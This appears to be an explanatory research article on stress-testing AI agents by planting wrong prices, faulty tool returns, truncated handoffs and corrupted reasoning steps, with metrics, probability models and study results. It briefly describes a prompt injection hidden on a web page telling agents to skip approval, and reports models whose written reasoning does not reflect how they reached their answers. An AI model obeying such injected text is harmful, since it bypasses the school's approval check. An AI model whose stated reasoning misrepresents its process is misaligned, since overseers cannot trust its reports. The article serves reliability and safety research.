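# Stress-testing AI agents against wrong documents, faulty tools and misleading agents

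## How an agent's answer depends on documents, tools and other agents

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search, and reads the result until it has an answer. Companies use agents to write software, research questions and handle office work. Much of what an agent reasons about comes from outside the model, such as a page from a search engine, a number from a calculator or a summary from another agent. If one of these is wrong, the final answer can be wrong even when every step of reasoning is sound. Researchers study this weakness by deliberately giving an agent a wrong input and tracing what happens to that input.

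An agent's reasoning chain is the sequence of written reasoning steps, actions and results that leads to its final answer. A dependency is anything outside the model that a step in that chain relies on, such as a document, a tool's output or another agent's message.

### A purchase in five steps

In an invented example, a school wants 40 copies of the current edition of a chemistry textbook. One agent, the buyer, works out the cost, and a second agent, the approver, decides on the order. Under school policy, the approver can approve orders up to $2,000 and must send anything larger to the head teacher. The book costs $62 and delivery adds 5%, so the correct total is 40 × $62 × 1.05 = $2,604, and the order should go to the head teacher.

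The buyer's model works from a list of text items. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent builds such a list. The list begins with instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The software around the model sends it the whole list, and the model either requests a tool call or writes a final response to the user, which ends the loop. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the list and sends the longer list back. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents similarly, as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model).

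The first outside item in the buyer's list is a document. Before the model produces anything, the school's software searches its own files for passages relevant to the request and puts the best match, the purchasing policy, into the model's input. Fetching relevant documents and adding them to the input before the model answers is called retrieval-augmented generation. Here the software adds the policy without a request from the model and leaves out the passages it ranked lower.

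Next the model requests a web search for the price, and the search tool sends back a bookshop's page listing the book at $62. Whatever a tool sends back to the agent after a call is a tool return, so this page is both a document and a tool return, and either label will do. The model then writes a line of code, 40 * 62 * 1.05, and a code tool returns 2604. The code tool has no access to the shop's page, so it computes with whatever figure the model typed.

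In the fourth step, the buyer sends the approver a short message with the quantity, the total and a note that the total exceeds the limit. Passing one agent's output to another as input is called a handoff. The approver's list contains its own instructions, the policy and that message, but not the bookshop's page. Based on this list, the approver refers the order to the head.

### The same purchase with one wrong price

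Now suppose the shop changed the title on its page when the new edition came out but forgot to change the price. The page lists the new edition at $45, the old edition's price.

| What enters an agent's input, or leaves it | Correct page | Outdated page |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing policy (retrieved document) | limit $2,000 | limit $2,000 |
| Price page (tool return) | $62 | $45 |
| Calculation (tool return) | $2,604 | $1,890 |
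| Message to the approver (handoff) | $2,604, over the limit | $1,890, within the limit |
| Decision | refer to the head | approve |

The outdated page put one wrong item into the buyer's list, which made every line below it in the table wrong. The code tool still did its arithmetic correctly, the buyer reported the total accurately, and the approver applied the policy as written. An inspector who checked each of those later steps against its own input would find no fault.

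Later steps treat the $45 as given partly because it appears in the input as plain text, with nothing to mark it as false. Bolin points out that each new prompt begins with the whole previous prompt, so every later query to the model includes the bad page. When the input list grows too long, though, the Codex software replaces it with a smaller list that represents the conversation so far. A summary of the textbook task could easily keep "$45 per copy" and drop the page it came from, leaving the model with less evidence for checking the price.

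An agent is usually right to rely on its tools. The school gave its buyer a search tool because prices change after a model's training ends. Anthropic's guide calls it crucial for agents to gain "ground truth" from their environment at each step, such as tool results or code execution. That description fits the result of a coding agent's test better than it fits a shop's web page, but both are added to the list in the same way. The guide also warns that autonomy brings "the potential for compounding errors", and the table shows a small example.

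### Where the error could stop

The agent could check the price against the model's own knowledge, meaning what it can recall from training without looking anything up. If the book sold for $62 when the training data was collected, the model may recall that price, and $45 will conflict with it. The conflict doesn't necessarily mean $45 is wrong, because the shop could have cut its price last week. An agent that always trusted its memory over its tools would catch this error but get every real price change wrong, so the conflict is at most a reason to search again.

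That search leads to a second source, the publisher's page, which lists the current edition at $62 and the previous one at $45. This shows that the shop's figure is wrong and how the error came about. Counterevidence is information like this, which is available to the agent and sufficient to show that a claim is false. A matching price from a second shop that copies the first would not help show whether the price is right. Last year's invoice for $45 would be accurate but would not settle the price of the new edition. If no page within the agent's reach has the right price, using $45 is a different and more excusable mistake than ignoring the publisher's page when it was in the agent's list.

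The approver is the last place the error can be caught. It can check that $1,890 is under $2,000 and, if the message includes the unit price, redo the multiplication, but both checks will pass. To catch the error, the approver has to get the price independently of the buyer, with its own search tool or at least by opening a link to the shop's page. Adding a second agent does not by itself provide another source of information. The automatic checks that Anthropic's guide recommends between steps in fixed sequences of model calls have the same limitation, since a program that compares the total with the limit will approve the order.

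### Silent errors, open failures and injected instructions

The outdated price is a silent error, which is a wrong input that looks normal, with no error message or broken format. If the shop's site had been down, the buyer would have met an open failure, which is a visible fault such as a timeout, an error code or an empty reply. Open failures can still ruin a task, but they give the agent a reason to try again or look elsewhere.

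In *ChaosLLM*, a framework for testing agents that call tools, Iannillo lists four ways a tool can fail: it can be unreachable, answer late, hang without ever answering, or return an incorrect response in the correct format. Only the incorrect response is silent, and Iannillo divides it into a slight drift from the true value and a complete scramble. The distinction is useful because some wrong values look more normal than others. A textbook price of $45 is plausible, but a quick sanity check would reject $0.45 even though it is formatted as a price.

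Handoffs can also go wrong silently, sometimes because something is left out. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of faults in the messages that agents exchange, points out that a message can lose part of its content and remain perfectly readable. Suppose the buyer had added "price from a reseller, not confirmed" and the software had cut those words off. Everything left in the message would be accurate, but the approver would not see the most useful part. Ordinary software exchanges data in fixed formats, so a missing field often triggers an error, but agents mostly write to each other in free prose, where no rule requires such a caveat.

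Wrong information also differs from prompt injection, which is text in a document or tool return that gives the agent instructions. A hidden line on the shop's page telling AI agents to skip approval and place the order at once would be prompt injection, and the danger would be that the agent obeys it. OpenAI, writing about how it trains models to rank instructions by trust, attributes injection attacks and several other problems to one cause: "the model may follow the wrong instruction." The outdated $45 price is a different problem because it contains no instruction, and the agent could use the false figure while doing exactly what the school asked.

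The standard defence is for a model to treat any instruction inside a tool output as information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives tool outputs no authority by default. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has the same rule for tool results, documents, search results and the outputs of subordinate agents. A model that followed the rule to the letter would ignore the hidden line but still multiply 40 by 45. Under Anthropic's document, a model should also judge how reliable its sources are. It may reasonably trust an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. A respectable bookshop with one stale price falls between these two cases.

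Wrong information can be deliberate or accidental. If a dishonest seller lists a false price on purpose, it still counts as wrong information, as long as the listing contains no instructions for the agent. Most of the errors that matter for the school are more ordinary, such as an outdated page, a misread table or a colleague's mistake.

### Measuring what the agent does with the error

To learn how often the buyer falls for a wrong price, a tester cannot wait for bookshops to make mistakes. The tester plants them, which is fault injection: deliberately introducing a controlled error into a running system to see what it does. Suppose the tester repeats the task with 100 different textbooks and arranges for one shop's page to list a false price for each. (All the figures here are invented.) In 20 runs the agent happens never to open the altered page. That leaves 80 runs exposed to the error,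 and in 48 of them the buyer bases its total on the false price. The adoption rate is the share of exposed runs in which the agent uses the planted error as true:

adoption rate = 48 / 80 = 60%

Dividing by all 100 runs would give 48% and would credit the agent with resisting errors it never saw. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) also counts only the cases where the false content appeared in a tool response.

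Adoption alone does not show that the agent did anything unreasonable, since it may have had no way of knowing the right price. So the tester also asks the model for each price with the search tool switched off. Say it gets 30 of the 80 books right. In the exposed runs on those 30 books, the buyer nevertheless uses the false price 12 times. The override rate is the adoption rate on items the model answers correctly without the planted error:

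override rate = 12 / 30 = 40%

In these cases, a bad page displaced an answer the model could already give. A model may be right once by luck, so testers have to decide what counts as answering correctly. Yang and colleagues ask three times without the tool and require at least two right answers. Testers could instead use a run with a working tool as the baseline, but that is a weaker test of what the model knows, because a correct page supplies the answer.

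Recovery means reaching the correct result after being exposed to an error. The buyer recovers if it sees $45, opens the publisher's page and reports $2,604. The two agents together recover if the buyer passes on $1,890 and the approver looks up the price and corrects the total. Refusing the false price is not enough for recovery: a buyer that reports conflicting prices and stops has not adopted the error, but it has not finished the job either. (For a school it may still be the best outcome on offer.)

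The test also needs to define what counts as a recovery. If the false price were $50, the total would come to $2,100, still over the $2,000 limit, and the approver would correctly refer the order to the head. Someone who checked only that decision would record a recovery, even though the wrong total shows that both agents had adopted the error.

To attribute any of this to the planted price, the tester needs paired runs, which are two runs of the same task that differ only in whether the error is present. The two right-hand columns of the table above are such a pair. Iannillo compares each faulted run with a fault-free baseline that uses the same prompts. Zhou and colleagues send both clean and faulted runs through the same interception software, which passes messages along unchanged in the clean runs, so the software's presence cannot explain a difference between them. A single pair is weak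 evidence because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same task can end differently even without an error. For a full test, the tester must also decide which errors to plant and how to grade the answers.

### Where fault injection came from

Engineers have tested systems by injecting faults since the 1970s, first by shorting connections on circuit boards and later by using software to produce similar disturbances. Netflix applied the idea to live services. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes the company's Chaos Monkey program, which shut down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours so that engineers would build services able to survive the loss. Chaos engineering is the wider practice of experimenting on a system distributed over many computers to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions. Like paired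 runs, its experiments compare a control group with a group that receives the fault.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) is one of several projects that have applied the approach to agents. Part of the motivation is the same as in earlier work, since many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by waiting for them, as Zhou and colleagues note. Existing tests of agents also left a gap. Robustness tests concentrated on hostile prompts, according to Iannillo, while benchmarks of tool use largely assumed that tools return correct values.

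Netflix's experiments mostly stopped machines, delayed requests or made them fail, and these failures are largely visible. An agent can go wrong while every machine is running and every request succeeds, so the newer test programs also rewrite the content an agent receives. *AgentCheck* (2026) alters the response to a tool call before it reaches the agent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) does the same for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside software. Its faults include wrong content, bad timing and broken formats.

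## Mathematical models of how an error spreads or is caught

A fault-injection test produces a rate, such as the 60% adoption rate in the textbook example, that is hard to interpret without knowing how a sensible agent would have scored. Simple probability models give a rough idea of what score to expect and what else a tester needs to measure. The probabilities below are illustrative unless the sentence names a source.

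### Errors that pile up over many steps

The best-known model treats a run as a chain of steps, each with the same chance of going wrong. Take a 2% chance per step and 50 steps. If the run succeeds only when every step is right, then

chance of success = 0.98^50 ≈ 36%

and about 64% of runs fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making agents reliable enough for business use, starts from the same calculation. With 99% accuracy per step, it gets 36.6% success at 100 steps and 0.004% at 1,000.

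The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on two assumptions stated in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026): steps fail independently, and the final answer is right only if every step is right. The second assumption rules out recovery, but an agent that mistypes a search and gets nothing useful can search again.

Suppose instead that a run already in error has a 10% chance at each step of catching and fixing the error. Let x be the share of runs in error. At each step, 0.02(1 − x) of all runs fall into error and 0.10x climb out. The share stops changing when these are equal:

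0.02(1 − x) = 0.10x, so x = 0.02 / 0.12 ≈ 17%

If all runs start without errors, the share in error after n steps is (1 − 0.88^n) / 6, because each step closes 12% of the remaining gap to the long-run share of 1/6.

| Steps | In error, no recovery | In error, 10% chance of recovery per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 12% |
| 50 | 64% | 17% |
| 200 | 98% | 17% |

On long tasks, even this modest ability to catch mistakes helps more than a large cut in the error rate. Halving the error rate to 1%, with no recovery, would still leave 87% of 200-step runs in error.

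People misuse the first model when they multiply a raw error rate over many steps and treat the result as a forecast. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, and in 20.6% of runs where they recovered from none. So about one run in five succeeded with an uncorrected error in it, which the multiplication rule treats as impossible. (Recovering from only some of the errors went with 18.0% completion, no better than recovering from none. Easier tasks may also explain part of the gap.)

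*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that splits a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors along the way. The multiplication rule still applies, but to the error rate left after correction rather than the model's raw rate. For an even chance of a million faultless steps, the rate after correction has to be about 0.7 errors per million steps.

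However, some errors cannot be undone. Finding the right price does not help once the school has placed its order. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. In the paper's illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly. Raising the recovery rate from 0 to 25% per step increases the share of runs that have not failed after 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. Recovery only delays failure in this model, since every run fails if it goes on long enough.

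The error and recovery rates need not stay constant either. Wang and colleagues report that edits by SWE-agent, a coding agent, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time when it ran on GPT-4, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may account for part of that drop. The recovery rate can be zero when an error is silent. In the textbook purchase, for example, the price was not checked again after the search.

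Measuring how the risk changes during a task is surprisingly difficult. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fitted agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he changed his mind, because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found a falling rate for every model. Torsell

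*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) retells a card puzzle from 1931 that helps explain why this evidence is weak. A card drawn from a full pack has a 3/13 chance of being a court card (a jack, queen or king), but if the card is marked, and only a fifth of marked cards are court cards, the chance is 1/5. A failure rate likewise depends on which tasks are included. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and half carry 10%. The average risk is 5.5% at the first step but only 2.2% among the runs remaining after 20 steps, because most runs on the harder tasks have already failed, while the risk per step on each task is unchanged.

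Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length cannot distinguish this sorting effect from a real fall in risk. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps on the same problem. Accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared, fell in every experiment, mostly because the longer version put longer lists in the prompt. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones.

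### When an agent should believe its tool

Following a tool can be good policy even when the tool turns out to be wrong, so a high adoption rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is gullible. Suppose a tool answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a book costs more than $50. It gets 95% right, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Because there are only two possible answers, the tool and the model disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong.

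| | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, model wrong | 950 | 285 |
| Model right, tool wrong | 450 | 485 |
| Chance that the tool is right when they disagree | 950 / 1,400 ≈ 68% | 285 / 770 ≈ 37% |

The last row is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim in light of new evidence. Here the evidence is the disagreement itself. For the 90% model:

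(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 68%

When a model and the tool disagree and there is no other evidence, the 90% model should follow the tool and the 97% model should keep its own answer.

An agent that follows this advice with the 90% model gets 9,500 questions right instead of 9,000. It also adopts all 500 of the tool's false answers, including 450 on questions the model gets right alone. Its adoption and override rates are therefore both 100%, but neither rate alone is proof of bad judgment, because the agent can't tell in advance which of its own answers are right.

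A model's confidence can range from near certainty on one fact to a guess on another, and an average doesn't show this difference. A good agent would therefore trust the tool on some questions and itself on others. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analyses this choice for people who take advice from an AI system. It defines reliance as the chance that a person follows the advice when it differs from their own answer, and compares this with what a rational decision-maker would do with the same information. It also distinguishes the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it on the wrong occasions.

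That separation matters because accuracy depends on when an agent follows the tool as well as how often. In the 1,400 disagreements, an agent that followed the tool in a random 68% of cases would get about 790 right. An agent that followed it only when the tool was right would also follow it in 68% of cases, but would get all 1,400 right.

In a planted-error test, the tool is wrong far more than 5% of the time. Unless the agent has some sign of this, it's unfair to mark the agent down for trusting the tool as much as its normal accuracy justifies.

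### Can extra information make an agent worse?

Free information never makes an ideal reader's decisions worse on average. I. J. Good published a proof in 1967, though Torsell traces versions of the argument back to Hosiasson and Frank Ramsey. Intuitively, a reader who has seen a message can still do whatever it would have done without the message.

For each act j and message k, let f(j, k) be the chance of receiving the message multiplied by the expected payoff of the act after receiving it. Then

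Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

On the left, the reader picks the best act for each message, so it does at least as well as on the right, where it must pick one act for all of them. If the 97% model always follows the tool instead of choosing message by message, it gets 9,500 answers right, fewer than the 9,700 it gets by ignoring the tool.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, lists the proof's assumptions. Looking must use no resources and leave the situation unchanged, and the reader must expect to update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. A language model is not guaranteed to meet these conditions. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false even for ideal reasoners.

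Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the theorem to handoffs in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. They define a message's value as the receiver's accuracy with the message minus its accuracy without it, and take a negative value as a sign that the receiver cannot effectively ignore errors.

The theorem covers the average over all the messages a reader might receive, not each message separately. If the 90% model always follows its tool, its accuracy rises by 10 percentage points on the 9,500 questions where the tool is right, and falls by 90 points, from 90% to zero, on the 500 where the tool is wrong. Overall, accuracy rises by 5 points. A test with only wrong messages would show the 90-point loss, even though always following the tool is the best policy available to the agent.

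### Stopping before the check is finished

An agent that searches must also decide when it has enough evidence, and it may stop too soon. *DRNoise* (2026), a benchmark that plants one false summary among true records, includes a mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, the agent chooses after each search whether to answer or search again. An evaluator keeps track of which answers are still compatible with the true records the agent has seen. Those records refute the false answer once they rule it out, which can happen before they identify the correct one. If r is the chance that the agent reaches a refutation before it stops, then

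chance of the false answer = (1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁

where δ₀ is the chance of giving the false answer without a refutation in hand, and δ₁ is the chance of giving it despite having one. An agent with a low r needs to search more. One with a high δ₁ has found the counterevidence and failed to use it, so more searching won't help much.

Next, suppose a refutation takes m stages. For the textbook, these might be finding the publisher's site, finding the current edition's page and matching its ISBN to the shop's listing. At every point before the refutation, the agent stops with probability at most s. If it continues, the search moves it forward at least one stage with probability at least p. With no limit on searches, the agent then reaches the refutation with probability at least

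[(1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p)]^m

A limited search budget makes this guarantee weaker.

*DRNoise* also constructs an agent for which the result is especially simple. Every search moves it forward one stage, it always answers correctly once it has the refutation, and it gives the false answer whenever it stops early. It must decide to continue m times in a row, so

chance of the false answer = 1 − (1 − s)^m

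With s = 0.2 and m = 3, the agent fails with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. It is always right when the false summary is absent, because it stops early only after seeing a ready-made answer. An agent can therefore score perfectly on clean documents and still fail about half the time when one is false. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent stops before the budget runs out.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the risk for agents that meet its conditions, and the constructed agent's risk equals that bound. Another agent with the same s could have a much lower risk, perhaps because one search exposes all three stages at once, or because it distrusts the summary and gives a different answer when it stops. The bound also depends on p being above zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing for an agent that never searches for the relevant records. The benchmark's experiments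 do not estimate s or p.

The formula has the same form as the compounding formula, but leaving out recovery is reasonable here because an agent that has answered doesn't go back to searching. Lowering the stopping probability s from 0.2 to 0.05 cuts the constructed agent's risk from 49% to 14%.

### Voting when everyone has read the same page

Another defence is to ask several agents and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

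Now let all three rely on the same web page. If the page is false and they all believe it, the vote is unanimous and wrong, and adding more agents changes nothing. How much of the gain survives depends on how much of each agent's 20% error comes from the page:

| Source of each agent's 20% error | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|
| Independent mistakes only | 90% |
| Page false in 15% of cases, the rest independent mistakes | 84% |
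| Page false in 20% of cases, no other mistakes | 80% |

In the middle row, even a million agents could not exceed 85% accuracy, because the page is right in only 85% of cases. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves a general version of this result. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading.

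Shared influences are sometimes less damaging. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a growing committee's error rate stays above zero only if shared circumstances can push its members' accuracy below one half. If they only make a question harder, leaving accuracy above one half, the majority vote of a large enough committee is still right. Correlation still makes extra votes less useful. With a correlation of c between votes, n voters are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones, so at c = 0.1 a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent voters.

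Actual language models can be much more correlated than that. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested majority votes among three trading signals generated by language models. Independent errors would have given 64.9% accuracy, but the vote achieved 59.9%, roughly the same as a single signal. The correlation was 0.96, which made the three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake even without sharing a false document.

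A vote also makes poor use of a single better source. If one of three agents reads the publisher's page and the other two read the bookshop's outdated one, the bookshop's $45 price wins two votes to one. To get the price right, the agents would have to compare their sources before they vote.

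## Experiments that plant errors in the model's own reasoning

Suppose the buyer in the textbook example finds the right price but swaps two digits partway through its reasoning and writes "40 × $62 = $2,840". It might notice the mistake a line later, or it might use the wrong figure in the total. Researchers study this by altering a step in a model's reasoning, letting the model continue and checking whether the final answer changes. Most of these experiments use maths or science questions and no tools, so the reasoning consists only of written steps, often called a chain of thought. The tester knows where the error entered, and the model usually has all the information it needs to notice it.

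### The 2023 experiments

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. If the answer is already fixed before the model writes the steps, damaging the steps should not change the answer.

The researchers tested a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of an invented population own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what share of the whole population owns at least four. It originally multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. Another model then changed 24% to 20% in one sentence of that reasoning. Continuing from there, the tested model got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose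 4.67%.

The final answer changed about 52% of the time on algebra problems but only 7% of the time on easy science questions, averaged over different positions for the mistake. The model needed its written reasoning much less on the science questions, since it could answer 96% of them without any, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) extended this work to other model families and found that a measure of unfaithfulness closely tracked accuracy, so a model that looks unfaithful may simply know the answer without written reasoning.

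An unchanged answer also doesn't show whether the model noticed the planted error, because ignoring the error and correcting it lead to the same final answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts responses to a planted error into three types. In one example, the question is about energy production in cells, and the planted step claims that the answer is the Golgi apparatus. The model may continue reasoning about mitochondria as though the step were absent, object that the Golgi apparatus packages proteins, or accept the claim and answer "Golgi apparatus".

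### When the last line decides the answer

Worked solutions in maths benchmarks often end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Garcia (2026) showed in *The Last Word Often Wins* that this line can largely determine the result of a test that plants errors in a model's reasoning. The main experiment used Qwen 2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The model answered 97% of problems correctly when given a complete, correct worked solution, and 6% when given only the question and no room to reason. When Garcia left every step correct and changed only the number in the final line, accuracy fell to 28%, and the model gave the planted wrong number in 63% of 500 trials.

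A separate run also tried the reverse, with wrong steps above a correct final line:

| Steps | Final line | Qwen 2.5-3B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Wrong steps did little damage as long as the last line was right. Correct steps gave only partial protection against a wrong one.

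Some studies damage different parts of a chain of reasoning and conclude that the important reasoning happens where damage lowers accuracy most. That conclusion can be wrong when the chain also states the answer. When Garcia ran such a test on Qwen 2.5-3B, damaging the first or middle third of the chain did not lower accuracy, while damaging the last third cut it from 97% to 21%, mostly because the answer was written there. With the answer line removed from the same problems, damaging the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points, and damaging the middle third had the largest effect, about 6 points.

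The position of the wrong answer mattered a great deal. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 59% of trials when it was the last line, but in 2% when it was in a header above the question. Who wrote the reasoning seemed to matter much less. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong final line 69% of the time even when it had written the rest of the chain itself.

Garcia also interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B while it was writing out its steps and asked for an immediate answer. After one step, it could correctly answer fewer than 4% of the questions it eventually got right. So the model needs the steps to work out an answer, but when it reads a finished chain, it tends to take the answer from the end.

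Garcia tested ten open models:

| Model | Accuracy, correct final line | Accuracy, wrong final line | Followed the wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 33% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 100% | 93% | 6% |
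| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Garcia used more than one version of the chains. On a single version, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong line 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Scoring also affects some rows. Qwen 2.5-7B often put a stray minus sign before its number, which Garcia ignored. Counting only exact matches lowers its figure from 100% to 30%, although its accuracy is zero either way. Garcia did not test the largest commercial models, and the result at 32 billion parameters is a reason to doubt that they would follow the wrong line.

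The criticism also applies more strongly to some older studies than to others. Garcia re-ran a version of Lanham and colleagues' method and found that removing the answer line reversed the conclusion about which steps mattered. But that version used GSM8K and a far smaller model. In the original experiment, the model wrote the rest of the chain after the planted mistake, including the last line, so a wrong last line resulted from the mistake. Lanham and colleagues' companion test, which cut chains short, seems more open to the criticism. In the TV example, it would first remove the sentence that names the correct option.

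Garcia recommends that testers measure accuracy on the question alone, record where each reasoning chain states its answer, and corrupt each part of the chain in turn. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) similarly tests AI judges of maths solutions by corrupting the steps and the final answer independently to see which of them a judge checks.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of reasoning, often with checks and changes of direction, before giving a separate final answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors at the start of this chain. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The planted step gave 3 + 4 as 6. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B continued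 from this error, found ten eggs left over and concluded its reasoning with $20. In its final answer, the model recalculated 3 + 4 as 7 and gave the correct $18, without mentioning any mistake.

On GSM8K problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave a right answer after wrong reasoning in 55% to 77% of cases, and corrected the error within the reasoning in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected the error openly in 43% of cases and silently in 20%.

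The models might recover silently because they have memorised the answers, or because they ignore the corrupted chain and solve the problem afresh. To test for memorisation, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new numbers and settings. Silent recovery remained about as common or became more common. To test whether the models ignored the chain, the researchers hid the question or made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above".

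| Model | Silent recovery, standard test | Question hidden | Answer refers back to the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 55% | 41% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B | 77% | 62% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 74% | 67% | 63% |

Recovery fell in every case but remained common in the larger models. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the error internally. The controls show that the models don't always need the question to recover, but the models could simply be redoing the sums, because the corrupted chain still contains the 16, the 3, the 4 and the $2. An opening phrase also can't force a model to rely on what came before.

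These results seem to conflict with Garcia's, where a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model followed a wrong last line 98% of the time. The tests differed in several ways, and the most important may be how much room the model had to answer. Phan and colleagues' examples show models redoing the calculation in the final answer, whereas Garcia's test asked for a single number. If that explains the difference, asking an agent to show its working in the final answer could catch some errors that would be missed by asking only for the total.

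### Doubt and recovery

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, planted errors in chains that nine open reasoning models had written themselves. They altered each chain at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and sampled eight continuations. The alterations included a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact, a random passage from Wikipedia and a harmless paraphrase.

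The models nearly always recovered, though the smallest did worst. Even after five wrong steps with reasoning in between, the two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy. But von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so they did not test whether a model can fix an error on a problem it finds hard.

Recovery often began with a phrase such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." About 15% of sentences in unaltered chains expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing a chain removed many of these phrases and caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though the content was still correct. But adding the word "Wait" after a planted wrong step improved results on logic problems by less than one percentage point, compared with up to 21 points when the planted text had led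 the model to an unrelated topic.

Recovery also takes more reasoning. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote chains 9% to 32% longer than before. Irrelevant Wikipedia text lengthened the chains by over 50% in every model.

### Errors the models make themselves

Planted errors are probably easier to fix than natural ones. In Phan and colleagues' GSM8K runs without planted errors, the three DeepSeek-R1 models reached the right answer in only about 7% to 11% of the cases where their reasoning had gone wrong. This is unsurprising, because a model that knows that 3 + 4 = 7 can fix a planted 6, but if it misunderstands a problem, it is likely to misunderstand it again when it writes the answer.

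A model's internal activity may still contain some sign of the error. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity to tell correct reasoning chains from wrong ones. It scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence, by contrast, was almost as high for wrong chains (4.55 out of 5) as for correct ones (4.87). Yuan and colleagues could not use the internal signal to fix the errors, but Phan and colleagues amplified a related signal and raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%. The gains on ordinary benchmarks were modest, which again suggests that planted errors are easier to handle than natural ones.

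Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, studied only failures that arose naturally. They had GPT-4o label the failures in 15,282 answers from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, then measured how often an answer with at least one failure was still correct.

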